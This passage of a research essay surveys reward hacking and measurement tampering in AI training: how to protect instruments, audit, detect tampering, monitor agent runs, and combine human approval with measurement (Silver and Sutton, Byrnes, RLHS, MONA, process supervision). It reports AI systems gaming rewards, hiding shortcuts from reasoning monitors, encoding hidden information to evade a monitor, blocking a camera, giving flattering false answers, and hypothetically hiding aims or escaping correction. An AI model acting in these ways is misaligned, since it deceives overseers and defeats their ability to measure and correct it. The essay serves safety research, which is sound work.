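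A cruder calculation with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose a habit becomes twice as likely each time it earns reward, and training lasts 20 rounds. At the start, a trick specific to one task is 1,000 times as likely as the general habit of working out what the grader wants. If there is only one task, both double 20 times, so the trick is still 1,000 times as likely at the end. If there are two tasks with ten rounds each, each trick doubles only ten times while the general habit still doubles 20 times. The general habit gains a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, on each trick, which makes it about as likely as each of them. With four tasks of five rounds each, it gains a factor of 2¹⁵ and ends up about 33 times as likely as any of the tricks.

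Training lasts 20 rounds in every case, so the difference comes only from the variety of tasks. The argument applies to any habit that works across many tasks, including a real effort to do what the user wants. That effort gets as much reward as reward-seeking when the grader is accurate, and less when the grader can be fooled. How far variety favours reward-seeking may therefore depend on how many tasks have faulty graders. The o3 results are consistent with the argument but don't test it, because they compare earlier and later points in one training run rather than runs with more and less varied tasks.

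## How can measurements be protected and tampering detected?

Li and colleagues repaired their clock only after about a third of the programs had distorted it. Designers can avoid this by protecting a measurement before training starts. Designs that remove the learner's incentive to tamper rely on assumptions that may fail in practice, so the instrument also needs protection.

### Keeping the instrument out of reach

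The simplest protection is to run the test and the scoring program on a computer the learner can't alter. Some of the programs that NVIDIA's researchers rejected had replaced the functions that report the time. A clock on a separate machine would have stopped them, but not the programs that moved work to a queue the clock didn't record, without altering the clock itself.

Isolation depends on the designer knowing every way the learner could influence the reading. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that this is particularly hard with agents that can run code or use the internet, because both tools create many unintended ways to pass a test. A school can't isolate an AI tutor from the student who takes the test, because the tutor has to talk to the student. But the school can switch the tutor off during the test and write new questions each time.

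A checksum, a short code computed from a file, almost always changes when somebody edits the file. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) uses checksums to monitor the code that computes reward. This would expose a tutor that rewrites the script that subtracts the 40, unless the tutor can also replace the stored checksum. It wouldn't expose leaked answers, because they leave the script unchanged.

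The baseline needs the same care. The school has to test the student before the first lesson and store the score safely. If the tutor changes the recorded score from 40 to 10 and the student then scores 55, the tutor is rewarded for a gain of 45 points instead of 15.

### Instruments that fail for different reasons

The school could also measure the student in three ways, such as a written test, an interview and an exercise in class. If the tutor falsely raises one of the gains by 50 points, the average gain rises by about 17, but the median can't exceed the higher of the two honest gains.

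Suppose the tutor has a 10% chance of fooling any one of three instruments. If the instruments fail independently, it has a 0.1% chance of fooling all three. But if they all take their questions from the same file, a single leak lets it fool all three, and the chance returns to 10%.

Disagreement between instruments is also a warning sign of tampering. The forum post *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* describes a vault with two cameras, where an AI that hacks only one of them leaves footage that doesn't match. A reader reviewing the post doubts that anyone can build such overlapping measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI to do. The post's own example of a power plant is a favourable case, because operators can check in several ways whether the plant really generates electricity. Research that people can judge only once it is complete would be much harder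 to measure in overlapping ways.

### How often to audit

An audit is a more expensive check of a sample of results, such as an interview by an outside examiner. Let honest work earn the tutor h, let tampering add t, and let a caught tamperer lose its whole reward and pay a penalty L. If the school audits with probability p, tampering earns on average

$$(1-p)(h+t) - pL$$

This falls below h, the reward for honest work, when

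$$p > \frac{t}{h+t+L}$$

Suppose honest teaching earns a reward of 30, leaking answers adds 50, and getting caught forfeits the whole reward and adds a penalty of 20. The school then has to audit more than 50% of tests for honest teaching to earn more on average. With a penalty of 420, it has to audit just over 10%.

The formula assumes that an audit always catches tampering. If audits catch only 40% of cases, the school has to audit 25% of tests at the higher penalty. At the lower penalty, even auditing every test isn't enough, because the tutor gets caught only 40% of the time and the threshold is 50%. A tutor that can coach the student for the interview might almost never get caught, and then no realistic penalty deters it. High penalties also hurt honest tutors who are wrongly accused. If one in ten audits of an honest tutor leads to a false accusation, auditing 10% of tests with a penalty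 of 420 makes that tutor lose an average of 4.5 of its 30 points.

Frequent audits with a moderate penalty early in training are more likely to work than rare audits with an enormous penalty. Setting L = 49,920 lowers the threshold to an audit rate of 0.1%, but a program that learns by trial and error responds to the rewards it receives, so a penalty it has never received doesn't deter it. At that audit rate, there is a 61% chance that 500 leaks in a row go unpunished, and each of them strengthens the habit. The training algorithm may also shrink a penalty that does arrive, as happened with the rare, disastrous errors of the forecasting model that became overconfident. A language model that has read about the audits might take them into account without experiencing one, but a designer can't rely on that.

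### Signs of tampering inside a model

Tampering is hardest to detect when it makes every reading look good. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's internal activity could reveal such cases. They first trained language models to predict the readings from a description of what had happened. A model that correctly predicts a tampered reading may have inferred the tampering.

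Each benchmark has two sets of cases. The trusted set contains cases simple enough for people to be sure that the readings are right. The untrusted set contains harder cases, some with false readings, and the detector has to separate real successes from fake ones without labels. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random real success above a random fake, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

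The first benchmark turns the Alignment Research Center's story about a guarded diamond into thousands of short Python programs. In each program, a list called the vault starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" then run code, and three readings report the highest shine of any item in the vault, the highest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake success, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while the protector's code has set the other two readings in advance.

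Three of the methods and their scores on this benchmark were:

| Method | What the detector learns from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of tampering | Trusted cases, compared with untrusted cases whose readings disagree | 0.93 |
| Strangeness | Trusted successes, compared with untrusted cases whose readings all look good | 0.91 |
| Exclusion | The overall verdict in every case except untrusted ones whose readings all look good | 0.89 |

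The first method works if failed tampering resembles successful tampering inside the model. The second works if fakes are more unusual than real but unfamiliar successes. The two methods let through 3.8% and 3.5% of fakes, respectively, when the cut-off was chosen without true labels.

The other benchmarks were harder. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI with a profit target, and in some of them the AI forged a bank's website instead of making money. Looking for evidence of tampering worked best but was far from perfect, and exclusion failed. Looking for evidence of tampering also beat the simplest methods on a rather contrived task about edited texts. On the last benchmark, where the task was to judge whether programs that pass their tests are correct, no method beat the simplest ones. A wrong program can pass its tests without tampering, so there may have been no evidence of tampering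 to find.

The best method has a weakness, which Roger and colleagues exposed by adding a note to each story stating whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The detector then learned to report whether the auditor would find evidence instead of whether tampering had happened, so it could not detect tampering that left no evidence. This is close to the failure that Christiano and colleagues feared, in which a reporter learns what people will believe. Retraining the whole model instead of adding a small detector on top brought some scores back to between 0.90 and 0.95.

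*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes a detector that needs no examples of disagreement. It records the model's internal signals on easy, trusted questions and flags any case whose signals are unusually far from that pattern. This is a simple form of the anomaly detection that the Alignment Research Center proposed, and it carries the same risk of false alarms.

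The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives a reason why methods that look for tampering in a model's internal activity might all fail. The Fermat test is a quick check of whether a number is prime. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17), if the test uses only bases that share no factor with the number. The test's calculation does not distinguish these numbers from primes. A model could likewise predict good readings by the same calculation for real successes and for tampering, leaving no difference in its internal activity for a detector to find. Better tests for primes exist, so the worry applies only if training finds a calculation that doesn't distinguish the two cases and nobody knows how to find one that does.

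Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into their data by hand, and no AI was trying to avoid detection. They expect their simple methods to fail in some important cases. The reviewer on the forum was keen on the benchmarks but disappointed that so few researchers had used them.

### Tampering or honest failure

A high score with little real progress behind it may come from cheating or from ordinary mistakes. A detector that treats every such score as cheating will raise many false alarms. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, separates the two by undoing the suspected exploit and recomputing the score, which falls if the exploit had inflated it.

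In his test, an agent has to check a list of orders against delivery records. Its visible score is the share of listed orders it has marked complete. It can cheat by marking unfinished orders complete or by removing them from the list. To repair the first exploit, the program clears the unsupported marks. To repair the second, it puts the orders back. Three example runs with six orders look identical until the repair:

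| What the agent did | Visible score | Real progress | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered all six orders, three of them with mistakes | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Finished three and marked all six complete | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Finished three and removed the others | 100% | 50% | 50% |

A school could do the same with a test. If the student scores 95 on the full test but only 45 on the questions that nobody leaked, the leak accounts for the difference. If she scores 95 on both, the AI tutor didn't earn its reward by leaking answers, though it may still have drilled her for the test.

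The repair needs a known exploit to undo and a program that can replay the whole run. Kezendirane used it to label 60 runs by a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. He then tested how well that same model, a more capable one and two fixed rules could find the exploits from the record of each run:

| Monitor | Exploit attempts caught, out of 14 | Honest failures flagged, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to look for any inflated score | 4 | 0 |
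| Llama 3.1 8B, told to look for two named actions | 13 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to look for any inflated score | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

Changing the prompt made the small model miss fewer exploits, but it then raised many more false alarms. The more capable model was better at telling exploits from legitimate attempts, although 14 attempts are too few to say by how much. The rules did best because they encode the same two exploits that Kezendirane defined.

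NIST (2025) uses a similar method on its own evaluations. Three models read the record of each run and rate their confidence that it contains cheating from 1 to 10. NIST counts the run as suspect if the average is at least 5. A monitor like this can only detect cheating in runs whose records it receives. When METR began testing OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026, the system didn't cover reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run of its most capable models.

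### Stress-testing the evaluator

Designers can use an evaluator stress test to find weaknesses in the test, clock or monitor before a learner does. They make some changes that should affect the score and others that shouldn't, and check that the score responds correctly. For example, they could add a 5-millisecond delay to a program on each of the processor's queues in turn. If the clock doesn't show the delay on one queue, a learner can hide work on that queue. For the tutor, they could reword the questions without changing the algebra. A student whose score drops from 95 to 50 had probably memorised answers.

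Kezendirane tested his monitors this way, using a new exploit that no prompt or rule mentioned. In this exploit, an agent that has finished two of its four orders adds two easy orders from outside the task and completes them, which raises its score from 2/4 to 4/6. Neither Gemini nor the fixed rules flagged any of 25 such runs. Most of Gemini's explanations mentioned the extra orders, but it didn't treat them as a way to inflate the score.

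The small Llama model flagged all 25 exploit runs and none of the 25 honest runs that looked similar. But for every run it flagged, it wrongly reported that the agent had removed orders from the list. It apparently reacted to any change in the list, so it might miss an exploit that leaves the list unchanged.

Stress tests would be just as useful for the detectors that Shihab and colleagues built before their work on stress-testing evaluators. On 2,156 runs labelled by experts, 78.4% of the runs the detectors flagged involved reward hacking, and the detectors found 81.7% of all runs that did. But several of the detectors compare the reward with the true objective, which the researchers could measure in games and simulations. A designer who could measure the true objective in every run would have little need for a proxy. The detector for reward tampering checks for oddities such as sudden jumps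 in reward, so it might never detect a tutor that leaks one more question each week.

A stress test covers only the changes somebody thought to try. Passing it rules out those weaknesses and no others.

### What the training record can't reveal

Every method so far uses information besides the learner's own rewards, whether trusted cases, known exploits or a true objective. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that some such information is unavoidable when verifiable rewards come from a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones.

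Suppose the checker has accepted 1,000 programs. All of them may be correct, or 400 may fail on inputs the checker never tries. The checker gives the same verdicts either way, so the learner gets the same rewards and changes in the same way. Because the complete training record is identical in both cases, an alarm based only on that record goes off equally often whether or not any programs are faulty.

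For the same reason, no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking correct ones. This limit also applies to penalising the learner for drifting from its original behaviour. The proof allows any pattern of errors that fits the checker's verdicts, so it rules out a guarantee, but a correction could still work by luck. The proof also doesn't apply to a monitor that can read a program and judge whether it works, because that judgement adds information that isn't in the record.

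The reward can rise while the learner gets worse. If the checker accepts a share p of the answers and a share q of the accepted ones are wrong, the share of correct answers is

$$p(1-q)$$

Suppose the share of answers a checker accepts rises from 80% to 90%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 30% to 50%. The reward has improved, but accepted correct answers have fallen from 56% to 45% of all answers. Wrong answers can also reinforce themselves, because those the checker accepts shape the next round of training. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, a learner kept improving when 10% of its accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it got worse from the beginning.

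The proposed remedy is to audit some accepted answers for correctness. The training algorithm then makes the wrong answers found in the audits less likely, and adjusts this correction so that it doesn't slow the rise in accepted answers. Unlike the penalty in the earlier calculation, this method identifies which accepted answers the model should avoid and leaves room for correct ones to replace them.

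One experiment tested audits on a small language model that had to replace a row of digits by following rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere. Without audits, the checker accepted 99.4% of the trained model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The audits were always right and the model had only one shortcut to unlearn, so a harder task would probably need more auditing.

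### Rewarding a detector's verdict

Once designers have a detector, they may want to penalise the learner whenever the detector raises an alarm. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google did something like this by accident. In a small training run that didn't feed into any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts depended on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers.

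Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with reward hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of it in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the increase in unmentioned shortcuts.

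A detector's verdict is one more reading, and its target quantity is whether the learner tampered. A learner can improve the verdict by behaving honestly or by becoming harder to catch, and training strengthens whichever earns more. Take the earlier example, in which honest teaching earns 30, tampering adds 50 and the penalty is 20, and suppose a detector checks every test. It catches 90% of open leaks and 20% of hidden ones:

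| What the tutor does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Teaches honestly | 30 |
| Leaks answers openly | 0.1 × 80 − 0.9 × 20 = −10 |
| Leaks answers secretly | 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 20 = 60 |

With the detector in place, open leaks are a bad choice for the tutor, but secret leaks still earn twice as much reward as teaching. A penalty above 170 would make secret leaks less rewarding than teaching, but only until the tutor found a method that the detector caught less often. Uesato and colleagues penalised an agent for moving blocks, and it learned to nudge them a little at a time, which was detected less often.

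Roger and colleagues nevertheless hope to train AI systems against a tampering detector. Their detectors read a model's internal activity, which may be harder to disguise than its written reasoning because the model needs that activity to plan the tampering. Nobody has yet shown that this holds for their methods, and they list it as future work. Google takes the cautious approach of not penalising its models for what they write in their reasoning.

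Designers can still use a detector whose output never enters the reward. When it raises an alarm, they stop the training run, find out how the tutor got the questions, close that route and go back to a version from before the leak. The tutor then has no chance to learn what the detector looks for. If the designers run training many times and keep whichever tutor sets off the fewest alarms, some pressure to evade the detector remains, because this could also select a tutor that hides its leaks well.

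## Can approval and measurement be combined safely?

The AI tutor's designers could reward it for the rise in a student's score and let her feedback change that reward whenever it leads to lessons she hates. Silver and Sutton sketch a general version with two levels. At the lower level, an agent optimises a combination of measured signals. At the upper level, a neural network trained on the user's feedback selects and weights those signals. The signals arrive all day, while the user has to give feedback only when something is wrong, so a little human data could direct a lot of learning.

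### A fitness reward that changes

In their fitness example, the network combines a user's heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. With invented numbers, suppose the reward at first gives 1 point for each beat per minute by which her resting heart rate falls, 2 for each extra hour of sleep and 1 for each extra 1,000 steps a day. The agent can choose among three plans:

| Plan | Resting heart rate | Sleep | Steps | Reward at first | Reward after her complaint |
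|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks and a regular bedtime | −3 | +0.5 hours | +2,000 | 6 | 6 |
| Runs before dawn and after dark | −4 | −1 hour | +8,000 | 10 | 4 |
| Sleeping pills | −2 | +4 hours | −3,000 | 7 | 16.5 |

The agent starts with the runs, which exhaust the user. She complains, and the network raises the weight on sleep from 2 to 4 and halves the weight on steps. If the agent can only send messages to her phone, it can't get her the pills, so it switches to the walks and the correction has worked. If it can order medicine, it switches to the pills.

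Changing the weights again won't help. The average of the runs and the pills is a fall of 3 beats, 1.5 extra hours of sleep and 2,500 extra steps, which matches or outdoes the walks on every signal. So at least one of the two bad plans gets a higher reward than the walks, whatever positive weights the network assigns.

A neural network can do more than set weights, though. For example, it could stop counting sleep after the first extra hour, in which case the pills would score 4.5 and the walks would score higher. But no function of these three signals can distinguish the walks from a plan in which a neighbour wears the user's tracker and produces the same readings. Only the user's own report would reveal the swap, so an agent that wanted to keep its reward would have a reason to influence that report.

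### The reply to the paperclip worry

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI uses up the Earth to make as many paperclips as possible. Silver and Sutton answer that signs of human concern could change the reward long before that happened. In a podcast interview, Silver said that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would switch to a different combination of signals "the moment it starts to create too many paperclips" and distress people. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

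Silver and Sutton compare the process to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when someone exploits them. They concede that, as with people, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also expect some risks to grow, because agents that act alone for months give people fewer chances to step in, and systems that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They think the time that real experiments take offers some protection, since nobody can finish a drug trial overnight. It would offer little protection with an agent that improves software, where an experiment may take seconds.

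Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on rewards that a person keeps updating gives some mathematical support for repeated correction, but in their model the robot never interferes with the updates.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement-learning agents, thinks a capable agent would interfere. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (April 2025), he argues that the two-level proposal would produce an agent that cooperates only while it benefits from cooperating.

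Byrnes first considers the rewards the network can choose from. Suppose it sets the weights on 100 signals, such as profits, body mass index and likes. If every combination would lead a powerful agent to do something dangerous, a sophisticated way of choosing among them doesn't help. Byrnes calls such a set a "100-dimensional snake pit". An agent that maximises the fitness reward could force the user to exercise forever and prevent her from switching it off. It could attach her tracker to a paint shaker, or drug her to lengthen her sleep. If she had asked it to help her learn Spanish over five years, it could bribe the examiner, or steal money in case paying for tutors or language research turned out to be useful.

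Adding user feedback gives the agent one more thing to control. The agent could force the user to report satisfaction, or alter people so that they show fewer signs of distress. Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that people's feedback could be the agent's whole objective, with the measured signals only a means to it. Byrnes replies that this version rewards control of the feedback even more directly.

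The sketch doesn't specify how the agent treats future changes to its reward, and the risk depends heavily on this choice. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, a change-ignoring agent would have no reason to influence the user's complaints, while a change-considering agent would try to prevent them. An agent whose objective is the feedback itself would try to produce good feedback by whatever means worked. Byrnes's second point therefore applies much more to the last two designs than to the first.

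His third point is about trial and error. Designers today train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time and to make a lot of money. But an agent that plans well enough will plan around a likely correction as it would any other obstacle, just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It might hide its aims while it gathers resources and copies itself to computers its designers don't control. He expects the change from useful to dangerous to be fairly sudden. Some agents would try to deceive their designers and fail before others succeeded, but the designers would probably train away the deception they could see and conclude that they had solved the problem.

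A correct reward might not ensure safety either. An agent usually chooses plans using a learned estimate of how good each would be, and training brings this estimate close to the reward only for situations like those the agent has met. If the estimate wrongly favours a plan to escape, the reward can correct it only after the agent has carried out the plan.

Byrnes doesn't expect good character to make up for these gaps. Most people have innate drives that make kindness rewarding, and language models pick up many human habits by imitating human text. An agent that gets nearly all its behaviour from reinforcement learning would have neither those drives nor those habits. He thinks that a safe reward function probably exists, perhaps modelled on human social instincts, but that nobody yet knows how to write it.

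### How much depends on the agent's abilities

The claim that every available reward is dangerous depends on which actions the agent can take. In the fitness example, sleeping pills were a problem only if the agent could order them. Byrnes supports the claim by inviting anyone to write down a reward and offering to show how an agent would game it. This challenge is persuasive, but it doesn't prove that no safe reward exists. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy is hackable, though a hackable reward doesn't necessarily lead to disaster. Marklund and colleagues' theorem about catastrophe assumes that the designer fixes the reward in advance. The two-level proposal avoids that assumption as long as the feedback stays honest.

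Corrupting the feedback takes much less ability than forcing anyone to exercise. Williams and colleagues trained a small chatbot that learned to single out the few simulated users who would reward harmful encouragement. It didn't need a plan to control its reward, because training strengthened whatever the users liked. This part of the objection already applies to ordinary products.

Evading correction demands the most of an agent, which has to foresee that its designers would intervene, hide what it is doing, and keep hiding it through many tests. Parts of this behavior have appeared separately, such as in Claude Mythos's deliberately imperfect solution and in the agents that broke out of their isolated network. People discovered both, so neither case shows an agent that could evade correction for long.

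Byrnes and Silver would probably agree that the two-level method can work for a fitness app that only sends messages. They disagree about whether experience with such apps is evidence about an agent that can plan ways to circumvent its designers.

### Sutton's response and a debate about buttons

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X that month, and Byrnes answered him there. In public talks, Sutton has mostly questioned the motives behind such worries. In one talk that Byrnes quotes, he points out that the AIs people fear "don't even exist yet" and asks whether people are projecting hostility onto something unfamiliar. *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports a speech in Shanghai that September in which he said that people and organisations who benefit from the fear stoke it. Those remarks don't address the fitness example or the problem of forced feedback. Byrnes notes that Silver and Sutton, in their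 own paper, predict what future agents will do by reasoning about the agents' algorithms, and says the same reasoning can be applied to the agents' motives.

A commenter under Byrnes's essay made a more technical case for optimism, arguing that reward hacking also makes agents less capable. An agent that writes research papers that only look right can't do much to speed up AI research, so developers may have to solve reward hacking before they can build anything very dangerous.

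Byrnes answered by proposing a reward button. A person tells the agent to earn a billion dollars and presses the button only after the money has stayed in her account for a waiting period and she has checked how the agent got it. If she never regrets pressing it, the agent is a good product, whatever its goals are. The rewards would be rare, but he expects developers to build agents that can learn from rare rewards anyway. He compares the arrangement to controlling someone with an addictive drug that only you can make. It would last until the agent could seize the button.

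The commenter objected that waiting for people to grade the work would destroy most of the value of automating it. Byrnes and the commenter also disagreed about AI safety research. Byrnes thinks the button would fail there because researchers have argued for years about which safety arguments are correct, so a person could easily reward a convincing mistake. The commenter thinks that checking an answer is usually much easier than finding it, in this field as in others. This disagreement matters for any plan to have AI systems do safety research for people to approve.

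### Silver's company

Silver has since left Google DeepMind to build agents that learn from experience. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*. In September it confirmed six senior hires, four of them Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, is investing too and offers the company access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. Silver's aim is an "endlessly learning superintelligence", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

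Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the system will use no pre-training and no human data. They work for Sequoia, which co-led the investment, so their enthusiasm is unsurprising. But the technical choice bears directly on Byrnes's argument. Such an agent couldn't pick up human habits from human text. However, it would learn in "a world built to teach it", and would have little chance to manipulate anyone while it stayed there.

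Kahn's article and the two investors' announcements contain no safety plan and no description of what the agent's reward will be. Huang and Lin call "Era of Experience" the company's north star, so that paper's two-level sketch may be the closest thing to a plan in these sources.

### Judging after the outcome

The reward button is an extreme case of a simpler idea, which is to ask people what they think after they have seen what happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, a simulated customer chooses among three products. The chatbot can see a table of each product's price and eight features, but the customer has to ask the chatbot about them.

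Liang and colleagues trained two small language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each task, they used 10,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter model playing the customer. One version of the chatbot learned from judgements the customer made straight after the conversation. The other learned from judgements made after the customer had decided what to buy and found out something about how the purchase had turned out.

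They scored each customer's real benefit separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

Training on immediate judgements raised satisfaction but lowered the real benefit below zero, so customers would have done better on average by buying nothing. In one conversation, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three televisions had it, but the chatbot trained on immediate judgements said that two did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none did, and over the whole of its training the real benefit rose until it was positive. It also did better on general tests of truthfulness, although it was trained only on shopping. In an online study with real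 people, hindsight training improved both the benefit they got and their satisfaction.

Training used simulated outcomes because waiting for real ones would take too long and could expose people to harm. A language model that hadn't seen the conversation predicted what would follow from each purchase, so the chatbot couldn't improve the prediction by making a product sound better. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the simulation contains errors, because the chatbot has no incentive to distort it.

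This protects against persuasion but not against a mistake the simulation always makes. If a simulator wrongly predicts that students who copy worked solutions will pass next year's exam, an AI tutor gets credit for handing out solutions. A shop is also unusually easy to simulate, because facts such as whether a television has 8K resolution can be looked up in a table. An opinion based on a simulated outcome is still a prejudgement by Silver and Sutton's definition, because the real outcome hasn't happened yet.

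### Approving one step at a time

A tutor that can influence real outcomes over several weeks might also learn to corrupt them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, therefore keep real outcomes out of the approval. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns to maximise only the reward for its next step, and an overseer looks ahead on its behalf:

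$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^{I} + r^{A}$$

Here r^I is any immediate reward, and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. Later rewards don't count, as if the discount factor were zero.

Suppose that on Monday the tutor can either give a lesson that will add 15 points to Friday's test or copy the question file, which will let it add 50. With a discount factor of 0.9 and Friday as the next step, an ordinary learner values the lesson at 13.5 and copying the file at 45. Under MONA, a teacher judges Monday's action alone. She expects the lesson to add about 12 points and sees no use in copying a file, so she scores them 12 and 0, and the tutor learns to teach. This works even if she doesn't recognise the copying as cheating, as long as she sees no value in it.

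The same rule can suppress good teaching if the teacher underrates it, which is the limit Silver and Sutton warn about. The tutor would also lose 5 points for a lesson that temporarily lowers a quiz score from 55 to 50, so it would give that lesson only if the teacher's approval added more than 5 points.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct tests that all had the same answer, which made passing them trivial.
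- A language model rewrote a loan application and then decided on it. A monitor looked for references to the applicant's nationality, which affected how the simulated loans performed. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in a code that it could read at the second step.
- An agent in a small grid was supposed to push one block to score. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera that watched it and score twice.

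MONA prevented these strategies in all three settings. In the programming task, where Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times, the MONA model earned less of the measured reward than the ordinary one but wrote much better programs, judged by thorough tests hidden from both models. The researchers had designed all three settings so that cheating would increase the reward, and the language models took only two steps per task. The results are therefore better evidence that the method can work than of how often ordinary products need it.

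Even a noisy overseer did well in these experiments. But when approval depended on actual outcomes, the agent could again learn multi-step hacks, despite being short-sighted. MONA therefore conflicts with hindsight feedback, which improves people's judgement by showing them real results. Simulated results may make the two compatible. Farquhar and colleagues allow an overseer to use prediction markets or whole research projects to make her estimate, as long as she doesn't use the real outcome of the agent's action, so a simulation would seem to qualify.

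The MONA paper proves, with the kind of diagram Everitt and colleagues use, that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current step, so it can learn to flatter the teacher. Making each step longer doesn't avoid the problem, because a teacher will struggle to judge a month-long plan in one go. An agent might also pursue a cheating strategy for reasons that its training didn't reward, such as a character it learned earlier.

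Farquhar and colleagues present MONA as a tool for much more capable agents, whose developers may have to give up some of the agents' ability for safety. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they think the risk from strategies nobody understands is still limited. Byrnes considers the loss of ability too great for MONA to be practical. He thinks powerful AI will probably need long-term goals, though he regrets this.

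### Supervising the reasoning

Paul Christiano made a related proposal in 2014, called approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if she thought about it for a long time, then takes the action with the highest estimate. It has no separate goal in the world to protect. If the overseer would disapprove of being misled or of losing the power to switch the agent off, an agent that estimates well will give lower ratings to actions that would cause either.

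The agent may understand its actions better than its human overseer does. Christiano suggested that she could get help from other approval-directed agents, starting with simple ones that she can check and using those to judge more capable ones. The scheme also depends on a model that predicts her considered opinion. This model can be wrong in the same ways as any other reward model, and nobody can check its predictions against an opinion that she never had time to form.

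Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun extended the idea from single actions to whole systems in their 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They want developers to build AI systems from steps that people understand and to check those steps, instead of training the whole system on its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its design, without having to launch many telescopes to see which survived. This approach also suits long-range forecasts and policy decisions, whose results may come too late to learn from. Stuhlmüller and Byun fear that if developers rely on systems trained on results, switching back will be hard.

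Experiments on maths problems give them partial support. In 2022, a DeepMind team led by Jonathan Uesato found that training a model on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as training it on each step, with less labelling. But the model often reached those answers by faulty reasoning, and fixing that required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback. The next year, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used reward models to pick the best of many solutions to harder problems. One trained on individual steps picked a correct solution 78% of the time, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers.

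For the tutor, supervising the process would mean a teacher judging each explanation and question. Macina and colleagues did some of this with pass-or-fail gates, which they used alongside a measured gain. But rewarding individual steps is not enough to stop a plan that spans several of them. The ordinary agents in the MONA experiments were rewarded at each step and still learned to cheat, because the algorithm added up the rewards and a bad early step could increase a later reward. Supervising written reasoning is also risky because a model may learn to write acceptable steps while doing something else, as Google's accidental penalty on reasoning showed.

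### The options compared

The table compares these combinations with approval alone and measured change alone. Delay is the time between an action and its reward signal.

| Source of the reward | What the agent can discover | What fools it | Delay | Who defends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of an output | Methods and results that raters recognise as good | Flattery, persuasive errors, facts hidden from the rater | Seconds to minutes | Leike and colleagues, for goals that nobody can write down |
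| Measured change | Anything that moves the reading | Gaps between reading and target, and tampering | Until the next reading | Silver and Sutton, as one kind of grounded reward |
| Feedback that adjusts a measured reward | Anything that moves the chosen readings | The same, plus pressure on the person giving feedback | Days for readings, longer for corrections | Silver and Sutton |
| Judgement after a real outcome | Methods people needn't understand, if they can recognise the result | Results that only look good, and control of the person or the button | Days to years | Silver and Sutton; Byrnes expects it to be profitable but eventually unsafe |
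| Judgement after a simulated outcome | Methods whose results the simulator predicts correctly | Consistent errors in the simulator | Minutes | Liang and colleagues |
| MONA | Plans in which the overseer sees the point of each step | Flattery or deception within one step | As long as the overseer takes | Farquhar and colleagues, for future systems |
| Supervised process | New combinations of steps that people can follow | Bad steps that look sound, and reasoning written for show | As long as checking takes | Stuhlmüller and Byun |
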